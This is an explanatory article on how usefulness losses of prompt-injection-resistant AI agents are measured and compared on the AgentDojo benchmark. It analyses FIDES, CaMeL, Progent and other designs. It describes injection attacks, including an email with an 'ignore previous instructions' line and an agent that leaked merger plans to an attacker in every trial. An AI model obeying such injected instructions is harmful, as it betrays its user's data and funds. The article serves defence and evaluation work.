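# How comparable and how reliable are published usefulness scores for secure AI agents?

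## What is a utility-retention figure, and how is it produced?

Utility retention is the share of an AI agent's usefulness that remains after its builders protect it against prompt injection. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a user's request by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a mailbox or move money. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. The attack works because a language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*) and takes in both as one stream of text.

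Some defences train the model to ignore such instructions, and others scan incoming text for them. A secure agent adds a restriction in the software around the model, which limits what untrusted data can make the agent do even when the model follows the instructions. The restriction makes the agent less useful because it blocks some harmless actions as well as dangerous ones. To measure this loss, researchers run the agent with and without protection on the same tasks, usually from a public benchmark called AgentDojo, and count how many it solves each time. Utility retention is the protected agent's score divided by the unprotected agent's.

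### One request, with and without protection

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of an agent asked to summarise the top three emails in a mailbox and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. An undefended agent does this in a loop. The software passes the request and a list of tools to the model, and the model replies with a tool call. The software executes the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then chooses again from the longer conversation. This task needs only two calls, one to read the emails and one to send the summary the model has written from them.

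Now suppose one email contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The model receives this text in the same conversation as the user's request, and nothing in the loop prevents it from acting on it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a similar test in which an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document and email the summary. When the document contained an injection disguised as a compliance audit, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials, although its prompt included a warning against leaking data.

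Costa and colleagues' remedy is information-flow control. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) counts this as one of four families of controls on agents, along with writing policies, managing identities and delegation, and checking individual actions. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data combines their restrictions. Trusted data combined with untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text drawn from both. A model's output depends on its whole conversation in ways that nobody can trace exactly, so by default it inherits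 the labels of everything in that conversation.

Before each tool call, the software then makes a policy check, comparing the labels with a rule for that tool. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two rules cover most practical cases. The trusted-action rule permits a call with real consequences only if the model decided on it in a trusted conversation. The permitted-flow rule permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient is already allowed to read that data.

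The first rule blocks the email task even when there is no attacker. The agent reads three honest emails. Because anyone can send an email, their text carries the label U, and so does the conversation from then on. The model proposes to send the summary, exactly as the user asked, and the policy check blocks the call. The software cannot distinguish this call from a hijacked one, since both come out of a conversation with the same label. Kolluri and colleagues let an outgoing message through if either rule holds, so under their policy the summary still reaches a colleague who was entitled to read all three emails.

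Costa and colleagues avoid the block by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's conversation. Their agent, FIDES, would handle the request as follows.

1. The main model, which does the planning, calls the tool that reads the emails. The software stores their untrusted contents in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model to summarise the contents of that variable. This second model has no tools. It reads the emails, injection included, and the software stores its answer in another variable.
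3. The main model calls the messaging tool and gives the second variable's name as the message. The software fills in the text at the moment of sending.

The policy check now passes because the decision to send came from a conversation that contains no untrusted text. Separating the two models goes back to Simon Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern. The separation protects the choice of actions but not the content, so an injected email can still make the second model write a false or empty summary, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge.

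Some harmless actions still fail in this design. Sometimes the main model has to read the hidden text to choose its next action (a data-dependent task), and opening the variable makes its conversation untrusted. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of the payments and account changes that would come next. *PIPETTE* (2026) attributes lost utility in CaMeL, another secure agent that isolates untrusted data, to the same cause: CaMeL can block legitimate calls whose arguments or order depend on what the agent has read. In other cases the model plans badly. In one Slack task, FIDES fetched a list of channels it did not need, and the untrusted list made the rest of the conversation untrusted.

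Hiding text from the model also lowers the score before any rule blocks an action, because the model has to plan with variables it cannot read. Costa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Averaged over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, their plain agent solved 84.3% of tasks, FIDES with its policy checks off solved 60.6%, and FIDES with the checks on solved 50.0%. As a rough division, 23.7 of the 34.3 lost points came from working with hidden text and 10.6 from blocked actions (calculated from the published table). With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the loss from hidden text was only 6.3 points. A low score for a secure agent may therefore reflect the model's difficulty with an unfamiliar interface more than the strictness of the rules.

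How much loss of usefulness a test detects depends on its tasks. In the summarising test described above, the protected agent stopped every attack and still completed the harmless version five times out of five. But the harmless task was to send a summary of an internal report to an internal recipient, and one of the tested policies blocks only emails to external addresses, so it did not apply. Measuring the loss of usefulness requires a larger and more varied set of tasks.

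### AgentDojo and its three scores

AgentDojo supplies such a collection. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments with invented emails, calendars, bank statements and chat channels, and wrote a suite of tasks for each. A user task is a request such as paying the bill in a given file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite, and places the injection in data the agent will read while working on the user's request.

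| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs | Typical user request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay the bill in a given file |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

These counts are for the first version. Later releases keep the 97 user tasks but add attacker goals, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses 949 pairs, 560 of them in the workspace suite.

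For each task, a short program gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent solved it, based on the agent's final answer and the state of the environment before and after the run (for example, whether the payment went out, to whom, and for how much). A similar program decides whether the attacker reached the goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose programmed checks over a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The checks are imperfect, though, and Costa and colleagues found that an agent with no access to untrusted text still passed some tasks that require reading it, partly through lucky guesses and partly because the correct behaviour in a few tasks is to do nothing.

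AgentDojo turns these verdicts into three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when no attack is present.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent solves the user's task although an injection is present.
- Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

Papers word the second definition differently. Debenedetti and colleagues require the agent to solve the task "without any adversarial side effects". *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) follows them, counting a run only if the agent achieves the goal and causes no forbidden outcome. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) has no such condition and defines the score as the fraction of user tasks solved when injected content is present. An agent that sends the summary to the colleague but also forwards the mailbox to the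 attacker would fail under the wording in the first two papers and pass under the wording in the third.

AgentDojo's checks sometimes count an attack as successful when the agent attempted the attacker's tool call but the surrounding software blocked it, which matters for secure agents in particular. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* therefore reports two attack success rates. In one configuration, excluding blocked attempts lowers the rate from 0.6% to 0.3%.

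The scores also have different denominators: benign utility is normally averaged over 97 tasks, and the other two scores over hundreds of pairs. However, *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses the same pairs for its attack-free runs and only removes the injection, so the same user task may count many times in the average. This kind of "utility without attack" gives more weight to tasks from suites with many attacker goals.

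### Points lost and share retained

Given a score for the secure agent and a score for some baseline, there are two common ways to state the cost:

points lost = baseline utility − secure agent's utility

utility retention = secure agent's utility ÷ baseline utility

A hypothetical agent that solves 80% of its tasks without protection and 60% with it loses 20 percentage points and retains 60 ÷ 80 = 75% of its utility. A paper could also report the same result as a 25% drop in utility. If another agent drops from 40% to 20%, it loses the same 20 points but retains only half its utility.

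Readers often have to work out which form a published figure takes. Costa and colleagues write that policy checks lower FIDES's utility on the Slack suite by 16.2%. Their table shows a fall from 63.8% to 47.6%, which is 16.2 percentage points, or about a quarter of the tasks FIDES had solved. Kolluri and colleagues write that deterministic defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by "up to 30 %". For an agent that starts at 80%, that could mean a fall to 50% if the figure is in percentage points, or to 56% if it is relative. *Bounded Agents*, which restricts the combinations of actions that an agent may take in one session, labels its results "UPR" and "utility preservation", but the numbers are plain shares of tasks completed, so readers have to calculate retention themselves. On its workspace suite, the secure agent loses 9.6 points and retains 90% of its baseline utility; on banking,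 it loses 10.0 points and retains 85%, because the banking baseline is much lower.

Retention is a ratio, so it does not show how useful the agent was to begin with. *PIPETTE* reports that benign utility falls from 93.81% without its defence to 92.78% with it for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, and from 50.52% to 49.48% for another, GPT-OSS-20B. Out of 97 tasks, that is a drop from 91 solved to 90 for the first model and from 49 to 48 for the second. Retention works out to about 99% and 98%, even though the second agent fails about half of its tasks with or without the defence. The invented agent above solves a larger share of its tasks than this second agent, although its retention is only 75%.

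Retention can exceed 100%. Debenedetti and colleagues found that several simple defences raised benign utility, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's instructions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results raised GPT-4o's score from 79.0% to 83.7%, a retention of 106%. Retention is also a net figure, because tasks that only the secure agent solves offset tasks that only the baseline solves.

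Even with all the results on the table, the figure depends on how one averages the four suites. Costa and colleagues' averages match a method that gives each suite equal weight. One can also weight the suites by their user tasks, or by their attack pairs, as *SPA* (2026) does for most of its results. With the plain agent as baseline and FIDES with policy checks as the secure agent, the same eight published suite scores yield three different answers (all arithmetic; the last row uses the 949 pairs of the later AgentDojo release):

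| Weighting of suites | Plain agent | FIDES | Points lost | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.3% | 50.0% | 34.3 | 59% |
| By user tasks | 81.9% | 51.7% | 30.1 | 63% |
| By attack pairs | 79.9% | 54.1% | 25.8 | 68% |

All three rows use the same runs. The nine-point spread in retention comes from the weight each row gives to the workspace suite, where FIDES does comparatively well. That suite counts for 25% of the average in the first row, 41% in the second and 59% in the third.

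Averaging is only one of the choices behind a retention figure. Before setting two of them side by side, a reader needs to know how each team settled several others:

- What served as the baseline. It may be an undefended agent, an agent with a light defence, or the secure agent's own software with its checks switched off.
- Which language model drove both agents, and which release of AgentDojo they ran on.
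- Whether tasks that the design cannot carry out at all stayed in the count.
- What happened when the secure agent needed the user's approval. *Bounded Agents* loses 13.9 points if every such request meets a refusal and 8.6 if a simulated user grants some of them.
- Who wrote the policies, labels and prompts, and whether they had seen the test tasks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* the same model under the same enforcement software, with the user's request repeated in both cases, solved 33.2% of tasks under one policy and 62.5% under another.
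- How many times each agent ran, and how far its score moved between runs. With 97 tasks, a single task is worth about one percentage point.

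## What is the secure agent being compared with?

Costa and colleagues' main results table contains three agents that could serve as the baseline for FIDES, and each gives a different retention figure. Costa and colleagues ran two main designs on GPT-4o: a plain agent that reads everything into one conversation, and FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables. They tested each design with and without policy checks on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with no attack present, and averaged the scores over five runs. The plain agent without checks is the undefended agent.

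The plain agent with checks follows the same rules as FIDES but cannot keep untrusted text out of its conversation, so the policy checks block many of its later calls. The software reports each block to the model, which can then try another way to finish the task.

| Agent | Workspace (40 tasks) | Travel (20) | Banking (16) | Slack (21) | All 97 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 81.9% |
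| Plain agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 40.8% |
| FIDES without checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 51.7% |

The last column is a calculation from the other four. It multiplies each suite's score by the number of tasks in the suite, adds the results and divides by 97. For FIDES with checks:

(59.0 × 40 + 41.0 × 20 + 52.5 × 16 + 47.6 × 21) ÷ 97 = 51.7

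In an average run, then, FIDES with checks solves about 50 of the 97 tasks. The undefended agent solves about 79, FIDES without checks 59, and the plain agent with checks 40. Dividing the secure agent's score by each of the other three gives:

| Baseline | Difference for FIDES with checks | Utility retention |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with checks | +10.9 points | 127% |
| FIDES without checks | −9.3 points | 85% |
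| Undefended agent | −30.1 points | 63% |

An author could truthfully report from this one set of runs that FIDES solves about a quarter more tasks than its rival, that it keeps 85% of its usefulness, or that it loses more than a third of it, depending on what it is compared with.

### Why the new design both helps and hurts

The four scores show the effects of two separate changes: replacing the plain agent with FIDES, and switching the checks on. The size of each effect depends on whether the other change is already in place (all arithmetic, weighted by task):

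| | Checks off | Checks on | Cost of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 81.9% | 40.8% | 41.0 points |
| FIDES | 61.0% | 51.7% | 9.3 points |
| Effect of switching to FIDES | −20.8 points | +10.9 points | |

Hiding text lowers the agent's usefulness score when the checks are off, but raises it overall when they are on, because it prevents many blocked calls. The checks lower the plain agent's score by more than four times as many points as they lower FIDES's, although the rules are the same. The size of the reduction therefore depends on the agent as well as the rules.

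The split of the total loss into parts also depends on the order of the changes, which limits what one can conclude from it. Switching the undefended agent to FIDES loses 20.8 points to hidden text, and then adding the checks loses another 9.3 to blocked actions, for a total of 30.1. Adding the checks to the undefended agent first loses 41.0 points, and then switching to FIDES regains 10.9. Both calculations are correct, but the FIDES design appears to lower the score in the first and raise it in the second.

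Costa and colleagues also tested a simpler design that helps explain the gain. It hides untrusted text as FIDES does, but the model can't open a variable or ask a second model about its contents. With checks on, this simpler agent solves 45.8% of all tasks (arithmetic). FIDES beats the plain agent with checks by 10.9 points. Hiding text accounts for 4.9 of those points, and the tools for working with hidden text account for the other 6.0. The 4.9 figure is probably too high, since some of the simpler agent's successes were lucky guesses.

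### Where the "8 %" and the "6.3 %" come from

The introduction to the FIDES paper gives two headline figures that seem hard to reconcile. The first is that, with GPT-4o and policy enforcement, FIDES "completes 8 % more tasks on average than a basic planner". The second is that, with the checks disabled, the machinery for hiding and revealing text lowers utility by only 6.3% compared with a basic planner.

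The 8% claim compares FIDES with the plain agent, both with their checks on. The figure matches an average that weights the four suites equally, in which FIDES scores 50.0% and the plain agent 41.9%, a difference of 8.2 percentage points. Weighting by task raises the difference to 10.9 points. The phrase "8 % more tasks" literally describes a relative increase, which understates the result, because FIDES completes 19% more tasks than the plain agent when each suite counts equally and 27% more when each task does.

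The 6.3% claim compares two agents that both have their checks off. The paper's results section shows that this figure is the loss with o1, but the introduction doesn't say so. With GPT-4o, the loss averages 23.7 points. The o1 suite scores in the appendix average 84.0% and 77.6%, which matches the 6.3% figure apart from rounding. Weighting by task would halve the o1 loss, to 3.1 points.

In consecutive sentences, "a basic planner" refers first to an agent with checks and then to one without, and the two figures come from different models. Someone who reads only the introduction could easily assume that both figures use the same baseline.

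None of the introduction's figures compares FIDES with checks to the undefended agent, the comparison most readers would expect. The paper's conclusion describes "a modest loss in utility" relative to systems without security guarantees. The calculated loss with GPT-4o is 30 points by task or 34 by suite, which is hard to call modest, and with o1 it is still 19 or 23.

A year later, Kolluri and colleagues shifted the emphasis, citing the FIDES and CaMeL papers for a loss of usefulness of up to 30%. Six of the eight authors had also worked on FIDES. For FIDES with GPT-4o, that figure fits the loss against the undefended agent only if the loss is measured in percentage points and weighted by task.

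### Averaging by suite or by task

Debenedetti and colleagues define benign utility so that every task counts the same. Averaging the four suite scores departs from that definition, because one banking task then carries two and a half times the weight of one workspace task. However, it also keeps the workspace tasks from dominating the result. That is a reasonable aim, since each suite stands for a kind of work and the number of tasks in it doesn't reflect how often people make such requests.

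For FIDES, the choice matters mainly because of the travel suite. With checks on, FIDES beats the plain agent by 22.0 points in workspace, 15.0 in banking and 27.6 in Slack, but loses to it by 32.0 in travel. According to Costa and colleagues, many travel tasks use tools that the rules permit even in an untrusted conversation, as long as no confidential data leaks, and none does in that suite. The checks therefore don't lower the plain agent's travel score, while FIDES still has to work with text it cannot see.

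Travel counts for 25% of the average by suite and 21% of the average by task. Without the travel suite, FIDES's lead over the plain agent with checks doubles to 22 points. If travel tasks made up more than about 41% of the benchmark, the plain agent would be ahead. (Both figures are calculations that keep the other suites in their present proportions.) Whether FIDES is more useful therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a company that wanted an agent mostly for travel bookings would have reason to choose the plain agent.

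The choice of baseline still affects retention far more than the weighting does. Averaging by suite instead of by task changes the three retention figures from 127%, 85% and 63% to 119%, 83% and 59%, a shift of at most 8 percentage points. Changing the baseline shifts retention by up to about 60 points under either method.

### The undefended agent and the cost of security

Comparing a secure agent with an undefended one shows how much usefulness an operator gives up by adding protection. *AutoDojo* (2026), which presents a benchmark that generates new attacks to test defences, calls utility on clean tasks "the most direct measure of the deployment cost of a defense". Two filters that scan incoming text, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut this utility by a quarter to a half on every model tested because, along with the injections, they removed harmless content that the agent needed. Progent, which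 checks tool calls against a policy, reduced utility by up to 7 points. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but had the largest loss of utility on four of the five models.

The plain agent follows no security rules, so developers also cannot weaken this baseline by writing stricter ones. Other teams can run the same agent, which gives it the best chance of serving as a common reference point. CaMeL's headline score uses this kind of baseline. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a retention of 92%. The same paper reports that Progent with GPT-4o scores 76.3% with protection and 79.4% without it, a retention of 96%. The comparable FIDES figure is 63%. Using the 127% figure instead would make FIDES appear to outperform both.

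Kolluri and colleagues argue that the undefended agent is an unfair baseline because nobody could responsibly deploy it where security matters. Real products that take consequential actions usually ask a person first. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can read files by itself but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. In the usual comparison, however, the undefended agent acts as though someone had approved every action, while the secure agent can fail a task because an action is blocked. Kolluri and colleagues therefore tested a plain agent that must stop before every consequential call. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model, it completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Against this baseline, FIDES has a retention of 206% (50.1 / 24.3).

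The objection holds for a buyer choosing between products, who cannot pick an agent that is not on offer. But the undefended score is still informative. If a secure agent solves 50 tasks and the same model without restrictions solves 79, the difference shows how much room for improvement remains. A comparison among secure agents alone would not show this. The undefended agent is also a real option in settings where it reads only data that its owner controls.

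*APPA* (2026), which presents a secure agent that can recover after a blocked action, leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation partly because frontier models already resist the benchmark's injections, with an attack success rate of 0% even when undefended. On such a model, AgentDojo would show how much a defence reduces usefulness but not what it prevents, and the undefended agent would look deployable. But resistance to a known set of injections is weak evidence of safety, because *AutoDojo* found that most of the defences that had suppressed the fixed attacks let a fair number through once the attacks were rewritten.

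### Whether the baseline is itself under attack

An attack can also make an undefended agent less useful, because an agent that follows the injected instructions may not finish the user's task. The baseline is therefore lower when the comparison uses attacked runs. Weighting Costa and colleagues' suite scores under attack by the number of user tasks gives 69.5% for the undefended agent and 52.7% for FIDES with checks. Compared with runs without attacks, the gap shrinks from 30.1 points to 16.9 and retention rises from 63% to 76%, although FIDES's own score hardly changes. In the workspace suite, FIDES scores slightly higher than the undefended agent under attack, at 64.0% against 62.8%.

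An agent protected by Progent scores lower than the unprotected agent in harmless conditions but higher under attack. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, utility under attack is 61.3% with Progent and 54.0% without protection. Retention is therefore 114% under attack, compared with 96% in harmless conditions.

Which of these figures matters more depends on how often attacks occur. If a share *p* of an agent's runs contain an injection, the average loss of utility is

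(1 − *p*) × loss without attack + *p* × loss under attack

For Progent this is (1 − *p*) × 3.1 − *p* × 7.3, which reaches zero when *p* is about 30%. Above that rate, the protected agent would complete more of its users' tasks than the unprotected one, even before anyone counts the harm that the attacks do. For FIDES with GPT-4o the loss stays positive at every rate, since it is still 16.9 points when every run is under attack. The case for FIDES has to rest on the harm it prevents. (The calculation is rough, because benchmark injections are not a sample of real ones and the two scores average over different sets of runs.)

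### A baseline with a light defence

An operator who rejects the undefended agent may still consider a simple defence that works most of the time. Costa and colleagues include one, the tool filter, which prompts the model at the start of a task to discard all tools the task does not need. After manual review, they counted 20 successful injections against it, compared with 152 against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with checks. But the tool filter appears only in their security results, not in their table of utility scores. The paper therefore shows how much security FIDES adds over the tool filter, but not how much usefulness an operator would give up by choosing FIDES instead.

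Adding a light defence to the baseline can raise or lower retention, since some light defences raise utility. Such a baseline is also much less secure than the secure agent. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a light defence built into AgentDojo leaves an attack success rate of 14.1% on its own, compared with 0.6% and 0.9% under the two policies the paper tests.

### The plain agent with checks and the value of a new design

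Costa and colleagues chose the plain agent with checks as their baseline for defences that enforce fixed rules. This suits their aim of showing that a better design can get more work done under the same rules. FIDES and the plain agent with checks use the same labels and policies, and after manual review the researchers counted no successful injections against either. Since security is equal, the difference in utility reflects the design. The undefended agent cannot serve as this baseline because it differs from FIDES in both design and security.

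This baseline's score falls as the rules become stricter, which can raise the retention figure even if the secure agent has not improved. On the Slack suite, FIDES with checks solves 47.6% of the tasks and the plain agent with checks solves 20.0%, so retention is 238%. Measured against the undefended agent, which solves 93.3%, retention is 51%. The first figure is so high mainly because the plain agent solves so few tasks under these rules. The FIDES paper also sets its own rules and labels, and their strictness affects both scores in the ratio.

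Kolluri and colleagues' objection about security also applies to usefulness. Few people would deploy a workplace chat agent that fails four tasks out of five, so the plain agent with checks is hardly a realistic baseline here either. The best earlier design under the same rules is a more demanding one. Kolluri and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they test their agent, Prudentia, against FIDES with FIDES's policies. With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completes 59.1% of tasks and FIDES 50.1%. This 9-point lead over a strong predecessor is better evidence of progress than an 11-point lead over an agent that wasn't designed to work under such rules.

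### The same agent with its checks off

A third option is to run the secure agent twice, changing the checks but keeping the prompts, tools and handling of hidden text the same. The difference between the two usefulness scores shows how the checks affect that particular design, which helps an engineer decide whether to relax a rule. FIDES scores 30 points lower than the undefended agent, and removing every rule would recover only about 9 of those points.

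*SPA* reports its main result in this form. Its agent writes a complete plan before any tool runs and cannot revise it afterwards. Switching on information-flow control lowers the agent's utility on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version of the benchmark in which tasks extend over several requests. The agent therefore keeps 55% and 56% of its utility (arithmetic). *SPA* attributes the loss mainly to integrity checks, which reject plans that pass untrusted tool results on to more sensitive actions. The paper calls all four scores "baseline utility", though they all belong to its own agent. The comparison therefore leaves out any usefulness the agent loses by planning everything in advance.

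This omission can make a very restrictive design seem to lose almost no usefulness. The stripped-down agent in Costa and colleagues' tests hides all untrusted text from the model and never reveals it, so the checks have almost nothing to block. It solves 46.2% of tasks without checks and 45.8% with them, so it retains 99% of its score (calculated from these figures). But it solves fewer tasks than FIDES, which retains 85% on the same measure. Ranking designs by retention would reward a team for moving restrictions from the rules into the architecture.

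An agent with its checks off also differs from an undefended one. Costa and colleagues counted 21 successful injections against FIDES without checks, about a seventh of the number against the undefended agent, because much of the attackers' text never reached the main model. How much protection remains varies with the design and the test. *APPA* runs "open" versions of its own agent and of FIDES as controls, and these reach 90.0% to 92.5% utility with attack success rates of 30.0% to 39.5%. The controls are there partly to confirm that the attacks work, so that an attack success rate of zero with the checks on is evidence that the checks stop them.

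*APPA* also tests its agent with single components switched off and the protection still in place. On a benchmark of long office workflows, utility falls to 35.0% without the component that plans a remedy after a blocked action, and to 56.5% without the one that lets the agent continue the work in a separate branch. No attacks succeeded in either case. These tests show which component keeps a secure agent useful, which cannot be learned by comparing it with an undefended agent or by switching off all checks at once.

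The baseline also determines which published figures can be compared. CaMeL's 92% is relative to an undefended agent, while the 55% from *SPA* is relative to the same agent without its checks, so the gap between them does not directly measure the difference between the two secure agents. FIDES has a figure for each baseline, 63% relative to an undefended agent and 85% relative to itself without its checks. It therefore looks much worse than CaMeL and much better than the agent in *SPA*, before accounting for the models the three agents ran on.

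## Are two papers testing the same model on the same benchmark?

A secure agent's score depends heavily on the language model that drives it. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with two OpenAI models on the same AgentDojo travel tasks, under the same rules. With the policy checks on, FIDES solved 41% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The researchers had adjusted the agent's instructions on GPT-4o and reused them unchanged for o1, so the gain doesn't come from tailoring the prompts to o1.

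### Why a stronger model helps FIDES more than a plain agent

FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, so its main model has to infer what each variable contains, write a question that will get a usable answer from the second model, and pass the right variable to the next tool. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names, which delayed the task or made it fail. They attribute o1's higher score to a better understanding of how to use these tools.

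The travel suite depends on this skill more than the others do. Costa and colleagues classify 90% of its tasks as having a fixed sequence of actions but needing the second model to extract something from the data. In each of the other suites, the share is below half.

The plain agent doesn't need this skill, and its average without checks stayed at about 84% with o1 (each suite counting equally). FIDES with checks rose from 50.0% to about 61%, with roughly three fifths of that gain coming from the travel suite. The share of the undefended agent's score that FIDES retains therefore rises from 59% to about 73% (calculated from rounded losses), and two teams could publish those two figures for identical software.

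### Does security get cheaper as models improve?

Costa and colleagues conclude that FIDES approaches ideal performance with better models, which suggests that the usefulness lost to security will shrink as models improve. Their results support this for only one part of the loss. The loss from working with hidden text fell from 23.7 points with GPT-4o to 6.3 with o1, but the loss from the checks rose from 10.6 points to about 17 (arithmetic, by suite).

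A better model makes fewer mistakes with variables, but the same actions are still forbidden. It can lose more points to blocked actions because a model has to reach a forbidden action before the software can block it. Suppose rules make a fifth of all tasks impossible, and without them the model would do equally well on those tasks and the rest. A model that would otherwise solve 50% of tasks loses 10 points, and one that would solve 90% loses 18, so both keep 80% of their original score. FIDES roughly fits this pattern, since its checks take away 17% of what it could otherwise do with GPT-4o and about 21% with o1.

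Defences that filter text show a different pattern. *Indirect Prompt Injections* tests a filter called the Sanitizer, a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious content before the agent sees it. The paper's detailed results without attacks cover four models (the last two columns are arithmetic):

| Model | Undefended | With the Sanitizer | Points lost | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
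| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 67.7% | 15.3 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.8% | 53.2% | 9.6 | 85% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.8% | 52.6% | 1.3 | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 38.1% | 4.6 | 89% |

The two models that solve the most tasks also lose the most points with the filter. One reason may be that a weaker model would have failed many of the affected tasks anyway, so removing useful text does less damage. Which of the top two loses more is uncertain, because the paper's main table lists 74.1% for GPT-4o with the Sanitizer, which would cut its loss to 8.9 points. Neither figure is evidence that the filter lowers a stronger model's score by less.

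Results on newer models are also mixed. With the defence in *PIPETTE*, the stronger and weaker models each completed one fewer task. Kolluri and colleagues report 50.1% for FIDES with o3-mini, a later but smaller reasoning model than o1. That is no better than FIDES's average with GPT-4o, although the two tests may differ in other ways. The direct test would be to run one secure agent on increasingly capable models from 2026, which neither paper does.

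The benchmark may also be too easy to settle the question. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with longer tasks, calculates that an AgentDojo task takes only three steps on average. A strong model may handle hidden variables well over three steps and still lose track of them over twenty. But the agent in *SPA* kept about the same share of its utility (55% and 56%) when tasks extended over several requests, so longer tasks don't always increase the relative loss.

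Results from GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, are now mainly of historical interest, though they can still show how two designs compared on that model. They are a poor guide to how much usefulness the same designs would lose on a current model, because the loss caused by the interface may have mostly disappeared while the loss caused by the rules may have grown.

### One model name, several baselines

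Even two papers that both report results for GPT-4o may not have used the same model. OpenAI released several versions, or snapshots, under that name, each identified by a date. The published scores for an undefended GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with no attack present, range from 69% to 84%:

| Source of the score | Score | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect version of AgentDojo (May 2024 snapshot) | 68.8% | By task |
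| AgentDojo leaderboard (May 2024 snapshot) | 69.1% | By task |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 79.0% | As published |
| *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, for Progent | 79.4% | As published |
| *Indirect Prompt Injections* (August 2024 snapshot) | 83.0% | By suite; 80.8% by task |
| Costa and colleagues | 84.3% | By suite; 81.9% by task |

Differences in averaging explain a little of the spread. When every task counts equally, the two highest scores drop by more than two points, and the four later results all lie between 79% and 82%. These four are still at least ten points apart from the two results for the May 2024 snapshot.

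The snapshot is the most likely cause of this gap. The leaderboard score for the May snapshot dates from June 2024. A year later, the same snapshot scored almost the same on a version of Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark rewritten for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, according to that version's documentation. The later test used different agent software and a revised set of tasks. Those changes therefore don't seem to have raised the score much by themselves, although this is a rough check and their effects could have cancelled out. The August snapshot, tested in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, scored about 12 points higher by task.

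The comparison doesn't fully isolate the snapshot, because the prompts may differ too. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, repeating the user's request raised GPT-4o's score by almost five points. In the detailed results of *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a similar change raised the workspace suite's score from 73.3% to 82.5% but lowered the scores of the other three suites. The average fell by 1.5 points with suites weighted equally and rose by 0.7 with tasks weighted equally (arithmetic). Costa and colleagues call their model only GPT-4o, so their experimental setup doesn't show whether they used the August snapshot.

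A ten-point difference in the baseline changes retention substantially. FIDES with checks retains 63% of the baseline that Costa and colleagues measured themselves, but the same result would be 75% of the baseline on the AgentDojo leaderboard. Copying a baseline from another paper is therefore risky even when the model has the same name.

Settings can differ within one paper too. *SecOPD* (2026) trains models to resist injections and compares them with the original, "undefended" model. The final trained models had a context limit of 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words), while the original's limit was 16,384. The lower limit could hurt the original on tasks with long tool results. *SecOPD* also ran AgentDojo with the setting that repeats the user's request, as did *SecPO* (2026), which also trains models to resist injections. Their baselines therefore include a light defence, even where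 a table calls the model undefended.

### From 629 attacked pairs to 949

AgentDojo itself has changed since 2024. The first version had 629 attacked pairs, and *SecOPD* counts 949 in version 1.2.1. The workspace suite accounts for the whole increase. It still has 40 user tasks, so the number of attacker goals must have risen from 6 to 14:

40 × 6 = 240
40 × 14 = 560

At least some of the eight new goals came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which made a modified copy of the benchmark called *AgentDojo-Inspect*. The copy's catalogue entry describes new workspace goals in which the attacker steals large amounts of data. AgentDojo's maintainers later added these goals and most of the copy's bug fixes to the main version.

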